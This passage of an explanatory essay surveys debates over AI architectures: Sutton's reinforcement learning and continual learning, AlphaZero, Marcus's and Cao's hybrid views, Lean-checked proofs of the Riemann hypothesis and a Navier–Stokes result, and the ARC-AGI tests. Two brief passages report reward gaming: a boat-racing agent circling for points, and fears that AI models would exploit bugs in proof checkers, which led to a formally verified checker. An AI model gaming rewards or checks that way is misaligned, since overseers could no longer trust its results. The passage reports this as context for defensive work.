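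His point about adaptation within a session is stronger. A model working on a mathematics problem may write that its approach is wrong and start again. Sutton didn't count this as learning from what happens, but he and David Silver wrote in a footnote to a joint paper that an RL system may adapt by any means, including in context. By that standard the model does learn from experience, and the remaining objection is that it loses what it learned when the session ends.

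Patel and Sutton also argued about how children learn. Sutton said that infants wave their hands and move their eyes without copying anyone, and that squirrels learn about the world without going to school. Patel cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who points out that nobody could work out alone how to hunt and prepare a seal in the Arctic, so people have to copy their elders. Sutton agreed but called such imitation a small addition to trial-and-error learning.

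This part of the debate has little bearing on machines, because they needn't learn in the same order as children. Patel notes that evolution first produced animals that learn by trial and error, some of which can also imitate, while AI companies built an imitator first and added trial and error later. He admits that the companies' order may not work.

### Why Sutton would not start from a language model

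Sutton expects language models to become another case of his "Bitter Lesson", because the supply of human writing is limited, while a system that acts can always generate more experience. Companies are trying to add to the supply with machine-generated text, but Sutton and his co-founder Khurram Javed call synthetic data "a big mistake", according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*.

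Patel adds, on Sutton's behalf, that most of the computation a language model uses goes into running it after release, when it learns nothing. Patel argues that this is a huge waste if the lesson is to find methods that turn computation into ability as effectively as possible.

In the interview, Patel asked why companies couldn't start with a language model and move on to learning from experience later. Sutton agreed that this need not be bad in principle, but said that in practice it always had been. He speculated that this was because researchers get locked into the approach based on human knowledge.

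Silver's own work provides a counterexample. MIT Technology Review's *How AlphaZero has rewritten the rules of game play on its own* (2019) recounts that his program AlphaGo learned Go by studying games that people had played. AlphaGo still became superhuman, and starting with human games didn't stop its developers from later building AlphaZero, which taught itself and was better.

Patel compares human data to fossil fuels, an analogy he takes from Sutskever. The supply is finite, but nobody could have gone straight from water wheels to solar panels. He expects a method that starts from nothing to win eventually, and he thinks that if language models reach AGI first, the systems they build will almost certainly follow Sutton's vision. He and Sutton therefore disagree mostly about which method will reach AGI first. The Bitter Lesson is weak evidence on that question because it is about which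 method wins in the long run.

### What RL with verifiable rewards concedes

AI companies have already adopted part of Sutton's programme by using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Much of the recent progress in reasoning and coding came from this method, so Sutton was right that imitation alone would leave a lot out.

But the companies have not adopted all of it. People still choose the tasks and build the practice environments, so Patel regards even this training as a kind of learning from human data. The models also stop learning once they are released. Transformer points out that models still struggle with open-ended situations where it is hard to tell which action deserves a reward, while animals cope with them.

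The reward also doesn't reflect most of what the model sees. An agent that spends an hour in a company's files comes across thousands of facts about the company, but a pass-or-fail reward measures only whether it completed the task.

Sutton has two remedies. The first is a value function, which predicts how well things will turn out in the end, so that the system can learn from each change in the prediction. In temporal difference learning, a method Sutton helped develop, the signal in its simplest form is

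δ = r + V(s′) − V(s),

where r is any immediate reward, V(s) is the prediction before a step and V(s′) is the prediction after it. Suppose a chess program thinks it has a 50% chance of winning, captures a rook and now puts the chance at 80%. Then δ is 0.3, and the program can reinforce the capture at once instead of waiting for the game to end. Sutton told Patel that someone who spends ten years building a company can learn from signs of progress in the same way.

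The second remedy is a model of what each action leads to. It learns from everything the system observes, with or without a reward. LeCun wants a very similar model, though Sutton puts more weight on learning it continually.

### The "Era of Experience"

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, published five months before the interview, Silver and Sutton (2025) propose that AI systems should learn from long streams of experience instead of short conversations. A health assistant, for example, could follow someone's sleep and activity for months. The systems would use sensors and laboratory equipment as well as text, and could develop ways of reasoning that people don't use.

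Silver and Sutton's most important proposal is to base rewards on the results of a system's actions. At present, an expert often judges a model's answer before anyone has acted on it. This limits what the system can discover, because it gets no credit for a good idea that the expert doesn't recognise. Silver and Sutton would rather judge a cake by asking someone who has eaten it than by asking an expert to read the recipe. Similarly, for a user who wants to get fit, a second network could combine heart rate, sleep and step counts into a reward, and change the mix if the user is unhappy with the results.

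A measurable signal is seldom exactly what the user wants. Transformer describes an early OpenAI experiment with a boat-racing game, in which the systems drove in circles collecting points and never finished the race. Silver and Sutton think that users' feedback could often correct a bad reward in time, but they accept that this isn't guaranteed and that autonomous systems give people fewer chances to step in. Real consequences can also be slow to appear. Silver and Sutton suggest carbon dioxide levels as a reward for a system that works on global warming, but no system could learn much from a few readings a year.

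The paper is more favorable to existing technology than Sutton was in the interview, calling it a powerful enough foundation, given the right algorithms. One of its main examples, the mathematics system AlphaProof, first learned from about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and then generated 100 million more through RL. Starting from human work and then adding far more through practice is very close to what Patel was proposing.

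Silver and Sutton also wrote that imitation alone probably can't produce superhuman ability in many important areas. The mathematical results of 2026 don't contradict this, because companies no longer train their models by imitation alone. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents* reports that Sutton said in June 2026 that generative AI can't evaluate its own outputs and so can't make real discoveries. The mathematical results fit less well with this claim. Sutton could answer that something outside the model checks a proof, but that would mean a language model with a checker can make discoveries, and his objection would apply only where there is no good checker.

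### AlphaZero

AlphaZero is the best example of what Silver hopes to achieve. Its network takes a position in a game and produces two things: a probability p for each possible move, and an estimate v of the final result, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. A search uses both to explore promising lines of play, and produces a better set of move probabilities, π. The program plays against itself by choosing moves from π, and records the final result z. Training then lowers

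(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a),

summed over the moves a, plus a small penalty that keeps the weights from growing too large. The first term improves the estimate of who will win, and the second makes the network suggest the moves that the search preferred. A better network makes the next search stronger, which in turn gives the network better moves to learn from.

DeepMind reported in *Science* in 2018 that AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess against itself in nine hours, on thousands of specialised chips. It overtook Stockfish, a leading chess program, after four hours. In a match of 1,000 games it won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest, although it examined about 60,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 60 million. The same algorithm also beat the best programs at Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess.

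Games suit this method unusually well. AlphaZero was given the rules, so it could compute the exact effect of each move, and every game had a clear result. Its opponent was always about as strong as it was, so a win and a loss were about equally likely, which is when the result carries the most information. Running a business or a laboratory offers none of these advantages. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier RL systems never moved from simulations to open-ended problems.

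AlphaZero also had to train separately for each game. Patel relayed Toby Ord's question about whether RL can learn only one thing at a time. Sutton answered that the developers had not been trying to build one system for all games, but he also said, "We're not seeing transfer anywhere." He blames gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights in nearly all neural networks, because it solves the problems it is given without favouring solutions that carry over to new ones. AlphaZero's network also learned by gradient descent, so the problem applies to Silver's method as much as to language models.

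### What Ineffable Intelligence plans to build

Silver left DeepMind and founded Ineffable Intelligence, which raised $1.1 billion in its first large funding round. A Google Cloud press release (2026) describes the company's goal as a "superlearner" that discovers all knowledge from its own experience, starting with basic motor skills. Ineffable expects the superlearner to rediscover language, science and mathematics without human data, and then go further. In an NVIDIA announcement, Silver says researchers have largely solved the easier problem of building systems that know what people know, and must now build systems that discover new knowledge. The announcement adds that this may require new architectures.

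This plan is much stricter than the one in Silver's paper with Sutton, which allowed for building on what exists. The big world hypothesis also shows a weakness in it. If the superlearner learns mainly in simulations, it can discover only what follows from the rules its builders put into them, and Sutton thinks the world is far more complex than any simulator. A simulation good enough to lead to new physics would have to contain physics that nobody knows yet. Mathematics doesn't have this problem, because its rules are enough to find new theorems.

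The company's hires suit a plan that starts with games. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, reports that three of the six people who joined Silver in September had worked with him on AlphaStar, a program that mastered the video game StarCraft II. Ineffable has no product yet. The forecasting company FutureSearch gives a 33% chance that Ineffable's first public result will involve games or other simulated environments, and a 23% chance that Ineffable will publish no result by the end of 2028.

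### Why new learning overwrites old skills

Sutton's claim about continual learning, in which a system retains what it learns during ordinary use, is the easiest part of his case to test. Some people who built today's models agree that continual learning matters. Jerry Tworek, who helped develop OpenAI's reasoning models and then left to found a startup, calls it one of the last missing pieces, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*.

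The obvious method, continuing to train the model on whatever it encounters, tends to damage what it already knows. A network with two weights shows why. Suppose its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and both weights are 1 because it has learned a task in which the input (1, 1) should give 2. A new task then requires the input (1, 0) to give 3. Only w₁ affects that answer, so training raises w₁ to 3 and leaves w₂ unchanged. The network now gets the new task right, but for the old task it outputs 4 instead of 2.

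The network could have handled both tasks, since the weights 3 and −1 solve them exactly, but nothing in training on the new task alone steered it toward those weights. Mixing in old examples will lead training to that solution, but developers then have to store the old data and retrain on it repeatedly. BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* reports that Oak Lab, which Sutton and Javed founded in July 2026, wants to avoid storing and replaying data, and hopes one day to run an agent on 20 watts, about as much power as a human brain uses.

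Long training can also make a network worse at learning new things. In an experiment that Sutton and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2024, a network learned to tell two kinds of pictures apart, then another two kinds, and so on through 2,000 tasks. Its accuracy on new tasks fell from 89% early on to 77% by the end, about the same as a network without hidden layers. The researchers kept the network able to learn by using continual backpropagation, which regularly resets a few of the least useful units.

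Sutton now calls forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind this algorithm, according to Sequoia Capital. That claim goes well beyond the experiment, which measured how well the network learned new tasks, not how well it remembered old ones. His proposed design, described in Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025), also gives every weight its own learning speed, which the system adjusts as it learns. This could let the weights that old skills depend on change more slowly, though in the two-weight example both weights have to change.

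### Notes and long contexts

Most companies avoid the problem by leaving the weights unchanged and relying on the context window and saved notes. This has practical advantages, because people can read, correct or delete a note, and one customer's notes needn't affect anyone else's model.

K2-Horizon's context window of 512,000 tokens holds roughly 380,000 English words, so an agent that read and wrote 50,000 words a day would still fill it in under eight working days. After that, the agent has to summarise or leave things out, when it may not yet be clear what will matter.

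Notes are also better for facts than for skills. A note can record that a client dislikes phone calls, but detailed notes on playing the violin won't make anyone a violinist. Notes may be nearly as good as learning if a model already reasons well and lacks only facts about its workplace, but probably not if the job takes judgment that people can't put into words.

### Models whose weights change in use

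Researchers at Google combined the two approaches in Titans, a design from the end of 2024. It contains a small memory network whose weights keep changing as the model reads. From each piece of text the model computes a key k and a value v, and the memory network M learns to produce v when given k. Leaving out a term that carries surprise over from earlier text, the update is

Mₜ = (1 − α)Mₜ₋₁ − θ∇‖Mₜ₋₁(kₜ) − vₜ‖².

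M stands for the memory network's weights, θ sets how fast the network learns, and α sets how fast it forgets. The more the memory's answer differs from v, the more the weights change. Sutton had complained that language models are never surprised, and Titans has a kind of surprise built in.

Titans found specific facts in texts of more than two million tokens more accurately than the models its developers compared it with. But those experiments used small models, and the memory was reset for each new text, so Titans retains more of a long session without learning anything that lasts. Google's 2025 follow-up, Hope, has memory parts that update at different speeds, so some follow the current text while others change slowly. It did better than comparable transformers on standard language tests, but it had only about 1.3 billion parameters, while K2-Horizon has 375 billion.

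Patel suggests letting the model decide when to train itself on something it has seen, much as it now decides when to run a search. Researchers have told him that training on everything the model observes works badly. Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning* describes a startup called Engram that wants to put a team's knowledge into a model's weights, so that the model knows the company as a long-serving employee would.

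One product already learns from its users in a limited way. In September 2025 the company Cursor said it was retraining its code-completion model on users' reactions and releasing new versions throughout the day. In the company's simplified example, the model gains 0.75 points if the user accepts a suggestion, loses 0.25 if the user rejects it, and gets zero if it makes no suggestion. A suggestion therefore raises the expected score only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

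Cursor's result contradicts Sutton's claim that normal use can't give a language model information about what was right. But the result doesn't show that a model can learn one person's job, because every user gets the same model and the task is narrow.

A better test would give two copies of a language model the same job for several months. One would have frozen weights and good notes, while the other's weights would change as it worked. The testers would compare how well each copy did the job and how much of its earlier ability it kept. If the copy with notes did as well as the other, Sutton's claim that a system must learn in its weights would look wrong, at least for that job. If the copy with changing weights did much better, companies would have good reason to stop freezing the weights. That result would not be a reason to stop pretraining on human text, because both copies would have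 started with that pretraining.

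## The view that the success came from what was added to language models

Gary Marcus thinks the results of 2026 support a different architecture because the systems that produced them already have one. Companies have added tools, programs and checkers to their language models, and he gives these additions much of the credit. Yuan Cao of Unreasonable Labs also wants to join language models to explicit symbols, but his argument is about what he thinks a trained network can never do alone. Mathematics is a good test of both arguments because AI had its greatest successes of the year there and outsiders can see fairly well what each part of a system contributed.

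### Marcus's case for hybrids

Marcus favours neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules, programs or logic. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, he proposes using neural networks to recognise patterns and older AI techniques to help with planning and reasoning. He warns that a language model can seem to have found a general solution to a problem because it does well on small versions, when only a proper algorithm would work at every size.

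Marcus's example is the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With n discs it takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, and a program of a few lines solves it for any n. Researchers at Apple found in 2025 that language models solved it with a few discs but failed with more. Marcus also cites a 2026 Tufts University study that tested robot-control models on a version with blocks. With three blocks, the best model succeeded 34% of the time, while a hybrid with a symbolic planner succeeded 95% of the time. With four blocks, a version new to the hybrid, it succeeded 78% of the time, while the models without a planner failed. The hybrid also used almost a hundred times less energy.

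The energy saving is impressive, but the collapse at four blocks is weaker evidence than it seems, because fumbled moves alone could explain most of the drop. Three blocks take 7 moves and four take 15, so a robot that knew the method perfectly but fumbled 14% of its moves would finish the three-block puzzle about 34% of the time and the four-block puzzle only about 10% of the time. A language model that can run code could also solve the puzzle by writing a short program itself.

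In May 2022, Marcus offered Elon Musk a $100,000 bet against AGI by 2029 and named five things that AI would still be unable to do by then. One was to work as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, and that prediction still looks fairly safe. Another was to turn arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check. That prediction is already in doubt, three years before the deadline, because Claude did a great deal of this kind of work for the Riemann hypothesis.

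In 2024 he predicted that methods based on checkable answers would help mathematics more than other fields, and so far this has held up well. But supporters of language models expected much the same, since RL works best where a program can score the result. The prediction's success therefore doesn't favour hybrids over language models with more RL.

In 2025 Marcus wrote that LLMs would continue to have uses for at least the next decade, but that anyone who saw them as a direct route to an AGI that transforms society for the good was kidding themselves. Hardly anyone would dispute the first claim, which is the only one with a date. The word "direct" in the second would let Marcus count almost any addition to a language model in his favour. His predictions don't seem to have led him to expect the proof in November. *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026) lists him among the commentators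 it surprised.

### Cao's net

Cao told Transformer that a language model is like a very dense net, whose mesh gets finer with more data and parameters but still has holes. The weights are fixed after training, so he thinks the model can only recombine what it has stored. He believes people keep revising a graph of connected concepts, and that this may be how our ancestors came up with ideas such as number and entropy. He wants to give an AI system a similar graph that it can change while in use.

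The argument is weak where it concludes that a model with fixed weights can't have new ideas. The axioms of mathematics are also fixed, and every theorem is in some sense a recombination of them, but mathematicians still find new theorems. A language model can also define a concept during a session and reason with it for the rest of it. Keeping the concept after the session is the problem of continual learning, and solving that does not necessarily require symbols.

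As a demonstration, Cao's company says an engineer asked its platform for a 3D-printed sheet that would be strong, flexible and light, and the platform suggested a layered lattice with scales like a butterfly's wing. The Transformer journalist and an editor then separately gave the same problem to Claude Opus 4.8, an ordinary language model, which produced a similar design that looked passable to them, though neither is an expert. Scientists have published papers on such lattices for decades, so the idea was probably in both systems' training data. It is hard to see how any single invention could prove Cao's point, because someone can nearly always find the ingredients in earlier work.

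### Who did what in the Riemann proof

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) explains it by comparing the number of primes up to n with the number expected if each whole number x had a 1/ln x chance of being prime. Under the hypothesis, the error in this estimate is never much larger than √n. For example, there are 37,607,912,018 primes up to a trillion. The estimate is off by about 38,000, and √n is a million. Levent Alpöge's proof, released on 20 November 2026, shows that the error stays within this limit however large n is.

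Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) explains that Lean saves mathematicians from repeatedly checking their work by hand. A much easier theorem, that there is always a prime larger than n, shows how the work is split between the author and Lean. The proof uses the number n! + 1, where n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. Dividing n! + 1 by any number from 2 to n leaves a remainder of 1, so all its prime factors must be larger than n. The author has to think of n! + 1. Mathlib, a shared library of Lean proofs, already contains the theorem that every whole number above 1 has a prime factor. Lean's kernel, a small program at its core, confirms that the conclusion follows.

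Alpöge provided the starting point for the Riemann proof. In his account, quoted by Mowshowitz, he had the idea of combining two quite different methods that worked together in a simplified setting, and then steered Claude to a similar situation in the real problem. One method developed from an argument by Sergei Stepanov, who had proved a version of the hypothesis for a different kind of number system. Alpöge's timeline runs from 6 October, when OpenAI announced a result related to Stepanov's argument, to 16 November.

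After that, Alpöge says, Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". Stepanov's argument uses a kind of repeated differentiation that whole numbers don't have, so Alpöge and Claude looked for a substitute in theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Claude suggested chaining √X theta lifts for a sum of length X, so a sum with a trillion terms would need a million lifts. Alpöge singled out this suggestion as the one that would make other mathematicians fall out of their chairs. He counted dozens of such surprises. The mathematician Steven Strogatz called the pair a skilled jockey on a very fast horse, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*.

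The checker's contribution is the easiest to identify. A computer can verify a valid proof of the wrong statement, so the first step was to confirm that Alpöge had proved the right one. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), two separate tools confirmed that his theorem matched the statement in Mathlib, and several independent checkers accepted the proof. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, explains that AI models had become very good at finding bugs in such checkers, and that some people worried an AI might exploit a bug instead of proving the theorem. He therefore wrote a checker that has been formally proved never to accept a false proof. The community used it on the Riemann proof, and the whole verification took about a day.

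Mathlib supplied the definitions, the target and much of the groundwork. In *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had described how they added the theory of the zeta function and a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis to the library. Mathlib is the only library the proof directly depends on, so Alpöge and Claude had to formalize in Lean any other known theorems they needed.

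Line counts are a poor guide to how much of the work was theirs. Mathlib has over two million lines, so the original proof was about eight times as long as the library it relied on. But within five days a version of only 76,000 lines appeared, less than 4% as long as the library. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein reports that computer checks confirmed this version too.

The proof is an awkward case for Cao. In March 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao said, according to Understanding AI, that people prize the Riemann hypothesis because a proof would need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. This proof joins Stepanov's argument to theta lifts, which sounds like a new connection. If that counts as recombination, as Cao could argue, then recombination is enough for some of the greatest results in mathematics. Whether the proof also contains new concepts will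 become clearer when mathematicians have studied it thoroughly. Alpöge wrote that he published it before mastering much of the mathematics around it.

### Ten thousand agents and a fluid

OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result, from September 2026, involved much less guidance from one person during the work. The equations describe how a fluid moves:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + ν∇²u + f, with ∇·u = 0.

Here u is the fluid's velocity at each point, p is the pressure, ν is the viscosity and f is any outside force. The second equation means the fluid can't be compressed. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow could "blow up", so that some tiny part of the fluid reached infinite speed. OpenAI proved that it can under a smooth outside force. Live Science reported that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. If they all worked the whole time, that is about 100 years of continuous work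 by one agent.

The agents built on mathematicians' earlier work. Quanta Magazine reports that OpenAI relied heavily on a strategy from Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Madrid who had broken with the methods most of their colleagues used. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Alpöge also relied heavily on that strategy for their solutions to closely related problems, which they produced with help from AI and announced 12 hours before OpenAI. According to Scientific American, Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI took on the problem after hearing which method he and Alpöge were using, and OpenAI denies this. If he is right, OpenAI's success also depended partly on the pair's judgement about which method was promising.

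Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) notes that OpenAI wrote out its full result in Lean. Lean therefore contributed about as much as it did to the Riemann proof, and Mathlib probably did too, since mathematicians who work in Lean nearly always build on it. The two results differ mainly in when people contributed. A mathematician worked with the model for weeks on the Riemann hypothesis, while much of the human insight for Navier–Stokes was already in the literature when the agents started.

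### Was Lean essential?

In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, published two days after the Riemann announcement, Marcus (2026) called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but argued that people had misread it. He wrote that current AI could not have done it without extensive guidance from an exceptional mathematician, and that the work had relied heavily on Lean and Mathlib, which hundreds or perhaps thousands of people had built over many years. He doubted that the success would carry over to medicine or business, which have no equivalent of these tools, and said it reminded him of Deep Blue's victory at chess.

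Marcus is right that a proof of this length needs a checker. Suppose a proof has 2,000 intermediate results and the model gets each one right 90% of the time. The chance that all of them are right on the first attempt is practically zero, and without a checker nobody would know where the errors were. A checker lets the model retry each result until it passes, which takes about 1.1 attempts on average, or about 2,200 in total. Experience supports this too. Aaronson wrote on the day of the announcement that no AI result with a Lean certificate had yet needed a retraction, while several without one had.

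But a checker is only useful if something proposes good steps. If the model were right only once in a billion attempts, the same 2,000 results would take about two trillion attempts. Lean can fill in some routine steps, such as simple arithmetic, but it was not the source of the idea to use theta lifts or of the number to use. Lean had existed for 13 years, and Mathlib for about nine, without anyone proving the Riemann hypothesis in them.

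Two other results help separate the contributions of the different parts. In July 2026 Alpöge used Claude Fable 5 to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*. The conjecture, from 1939, is that certain functions built from polynomials can always be reversed by functions of the same kind. For example, (x, y) → (x + y², y) is reversed by (x, y) → (x − y², y). Claude's counterexample is only 216 characters long, according to Human Progress' *AI helps disprove 87 year old mathematical conjecture*, so anyone with ordinary algebra software can confirm it. Neither Lean nor Mathlib was essential to that result.

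The other case is an earlier discovery about the zeta function. Someone asked Claude to settle the Riemann hypothesis, and it failed but found a different result, wrote it up and recommended that a human number theorist check it. According to Anthropic, two of its mathematicians examined the work while Claude and another employee formalised the result in Lean, so Claude had found the result before anyone formalised it. Both cases suggest that the model can have good mathematical ideas without Lean, and that Lean matters most when an argument is too long for people to check. The Riemann proof was an extreme case, since Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to over 250,000 pages.

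Marcus also describes Lean as special-purpose. But Microsoft developed it in the early 2010s to check that software works as intended, and it spread to mathematics afterwards, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. So it is already used in at least one commercially important field outside mathematics. Mathlib is much more specialised, as Marcus says.

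The comparison with Deep Blue is less convincing, because Claude models are not limited to one kind of task. Häggström notes that Alpöge used an unreleased model, so the public can't yet see what else it does well, but it would be surprising if it could only do mathematics. Marcus also calls Deep Blue a triumph of brute force. Tao thought the Jacobian counterexample was very unlikely to have come from brute force, and Claude's suggestion about theta lifts doesn't sound like brute force either.

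Others have drawn different lessons from board games. Buckmaster called the Navier–Stokes result "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment", which Scientific American took to mean a complete change in how people see machine intelligence, almost the opposite of what Marcus meant. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, preferred to compare the proof to move 37, which DeepMind's AlphaGo played in 2016 and which experts first took for a mistake and later admired. That comparison fits Claude's suggestion better, although AlphaGo was as narrow as Deep Blue.

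Marcus has a stronger argument that doesn't depend on Deep Blue. A general model may still need a good checker to do its best work, and most fields don't have one. If so, the model's breadth is weak evidence that it can repeat this kind of success in many fields.

### What has changed inside the models

Developers have also changed the network itself, in ways that have nothing to do with symbols. The most common change is the mixture of experts. In an ordinary transformer, every token passes through all of each layer. In a mixture-of-experts layer, a small router chooses a few sub-networks, called experts, for each token x, and the layer outputs

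y = Σ gᵢ(x) Eᵢ(x),

where the sum runs over the chosen experts, Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i and gᵢ(x) is the weight that the router gives it. This is how the largest K2-Horizon model gets by with about 6% of its parameters for each token.

A second change reduces the cost of attention. Attention compares every token with all the earlier ones, so a text 64 times as long needs about 4,096 times as many comparisons. That is the difference between 8,000 tokens and 512,000. A recurrent or state-space layer avoids this by keeping a running summary h of fixed size, which it updates with each new token:

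hₜ = Ahₜ₋₁ + Bxₜ.

A and B control what the layer keeps and what it adds. The amount of computation now grows only in proportion to the length of the text, but a summary of fixed size has to lose some detail. Hybrid models use these layers for most of the network and keep attention in the rest, so that the model can still look up an exact name or number. In Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, from 2025, three layers in four use a fixed-size summary. But the Chinese company MiniMax, which used a hybrid early in 2025, went back to full attention for its M2 model that October after finding that the hybrid was worse at multi-step reasoning.

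Diffusion language models change the most. They start with an answer made entirely of blanks, fill in many at once, and can erase the words with the lowest confidence scores and try again. This avoids the left-to-right writing that LeCun blames for accumulating errors. But the models still learn from text, by filling in missing words.

| Change | Still a transformer? | Still predicts the next token? | Examples from 2025 |
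|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts | Yes | Yes | Google's Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek-R1, OpenAI's gpt-oss |
| Attention mixed with recurrent or state-space layers | Partly | Yes | Qwen3-Next, IBM's Granite 4.0 |
| Diffusion | Usually | No | LLaDA, Google's experimental Gemini Diffusion |

In their 2025 survey *The End of Transformers?*, Alexander Fichtl and colleagues found no non-transformer among the top models. That is probably still true, but outsiders can't confirm it because Anthropic and OpenAI don't publish the designs of their best models. Any of those models could contain recurrent layers, and customers couldn't tell. The answer also depends on whether a model with attention in a quarter of its layers counts as a transformer.

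These changes give little support to Marcus and Cao's view. Most make language models cheaper or faster, and none adds explicit rules or concepts. If additions explain the success of 2026, the important ones are probably the tools outside the network or the RL that trained models to use them.

### A new architecture, or a success of the old one?

One answer is that a language model with Lean is a new architecture, because the combination can do something a network can't do alone. A network works with probabilities, so even an excellent one will sometimes give a wrong answer a high probability. With Lean, the system can reject every invalid proof, and its final answer is as certain as anything in mathematics. That certainty comes from explicit logical rules that people wrote by hand. Marcus spent years asking for systems that combine networks with such rules, while many of his opponents said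 that bigger networks would be enough.

The other answer is that this is a success of the old architecture, because nobody had to build Lean into Claude. Lean proofs and the error messages from failed proofs are text, so a language model can learn to write Lean the same way it learns to write Python, with the same kind of network and the same kinds of training.

Alpöge's work needed both a language model and a proof checker, but better models account for most of what changed between 2023 and 2026. Claude could probably still have helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis using a different checker from Lean, such as Isabelle or Rocq, with a comparable library. Lean could not have compensated for replacing Claude with a language model from 2023.

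If every language model with a tool counts as neurosymbolic, so does a chatbot with a calculator, and nearly every AI company is already doing what Marcus recommends. His view would then be correct but give researchers little guidance about what to build next. Cao's company is betting on a narrower version, that developers must design the symbolic part into the system and can't leave a general model to pick up tools. The most famous mathematical result of 2026 counts somewhat against that version, because it came from a general language model and a checker that people had built for their own use.

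## Whether these systems can learn something unfamiliar

When Claude worked on the Riemann hypothesis, it could draw on centuries of published mathematics. LeCun, Sutton, Marcus and Cao want to fix language models in different ways, but they all expect the models to do badly on problems where nothing they have stored will help. François Chollet, an AI researcher who long expected the same, designed a series of tests called ARC-AGI to check whether they do.

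### Learning speed as the measure of intelligence

In 2019 Chollet proposed defining intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. On this definition, being good at a task proves little unless we know how much practice it took. If two people reach the same level at chess, one after 50 games and the other after 5,000, the first is more intelligent by this measure. AlphaZero plays superbly but learned very inefficiently, since it played 44 million games against itself. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded with Mike Knoop, now runs the tests. Its *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

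The definition needs a rule about what counts as practice because, before the test begins, a model has trained on trillions of tokens and a person has had years of experience. Chollet's tests count only experience with the new task. They also avoid language and specialist knowledge, and rely on concepts that nearly everyone has, such as objects, simple geometry, gravity and creatures that pursue goals. This design allows a direct comparison between people and machines, but it favors language models because it doesn't count the amount of text they needed for training.

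In a 2024 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Chollet called LLMs a dead end for AGI. He said OpenAI had set progress back five to ten years by drawing money away from other approaches (Afifi-Sabet, *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*). OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1 and o3, then did far better on his test than earlier language models. By the end of 2025, ARC Prize (2025) considered reasoning systems "on par with the invention of LLMs".

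Chollet and his colleagues still think that a language model without reasoning can only retrieve and blend patterns from its training data. They credit reasoning models with some real ability to adapt, but as of spring 2026 they thought this ability depended on the model knowing the field well and on the field providing exact feedback about whether an answer was right. They pointed out that human reasoning does not depend on knowing the field in this way.

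It is hard to say how wrong Chollet was in 2024, because o3 was a language model with further training by RL. Anyone who counts it as an LLM can say that LLMs got past the supposed dead end within months, while Chollet can say that reasoning was the missing idea. Pretraining alone was not enough, but o3 was still built on a pretrained network.

### Puzzles with coloured grids

Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-1, the 2019 test, shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Real puzzles use grids of up to 30 × 30 cells and up to ten colours. In the smaller, made-up example below, B is blue, G is green, R is red and a dash is an empty cell.

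| Row | Example 1, before | Example 1, after | Example 2, before | Example 2, after | Test, before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | B – – | – – – | – R – | – – – | G – B |
| Middle | – – – | – – – | – B – | – R – | – – – |
| Bottom | – – G | B – G | – – – | – B – | R – – |

Both examples fit a rule in which every coloured cell falls until it hits the floor or another cell. Example 1 would also fit a rule that moves every coloured cell to the bottom row, but in Example 2 red stops in the middle row, on top of blue. Under the falling rule, green in the test grid lands on red in the left column, and blue falls to the bottom right corner. The next puzzle will have a different rule, so memorising this answer won't help solve it.

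In a 2020 competition, the best program searched through combinations of hand-written operations and solved about 20% of the puzzles. In 2024 an entry reached 53.5% with test-time training, in which a network trains briefly on the examples in the puzzle it is about to solve. ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, kept the format but required several steps of reasoning, so a puzzle took people about five minutes instead of 30 seconds. In December 2025 the best commercial model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 37.6% on it. By November 2026, according to ARC Prize's *Results*, the top scores were 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2.

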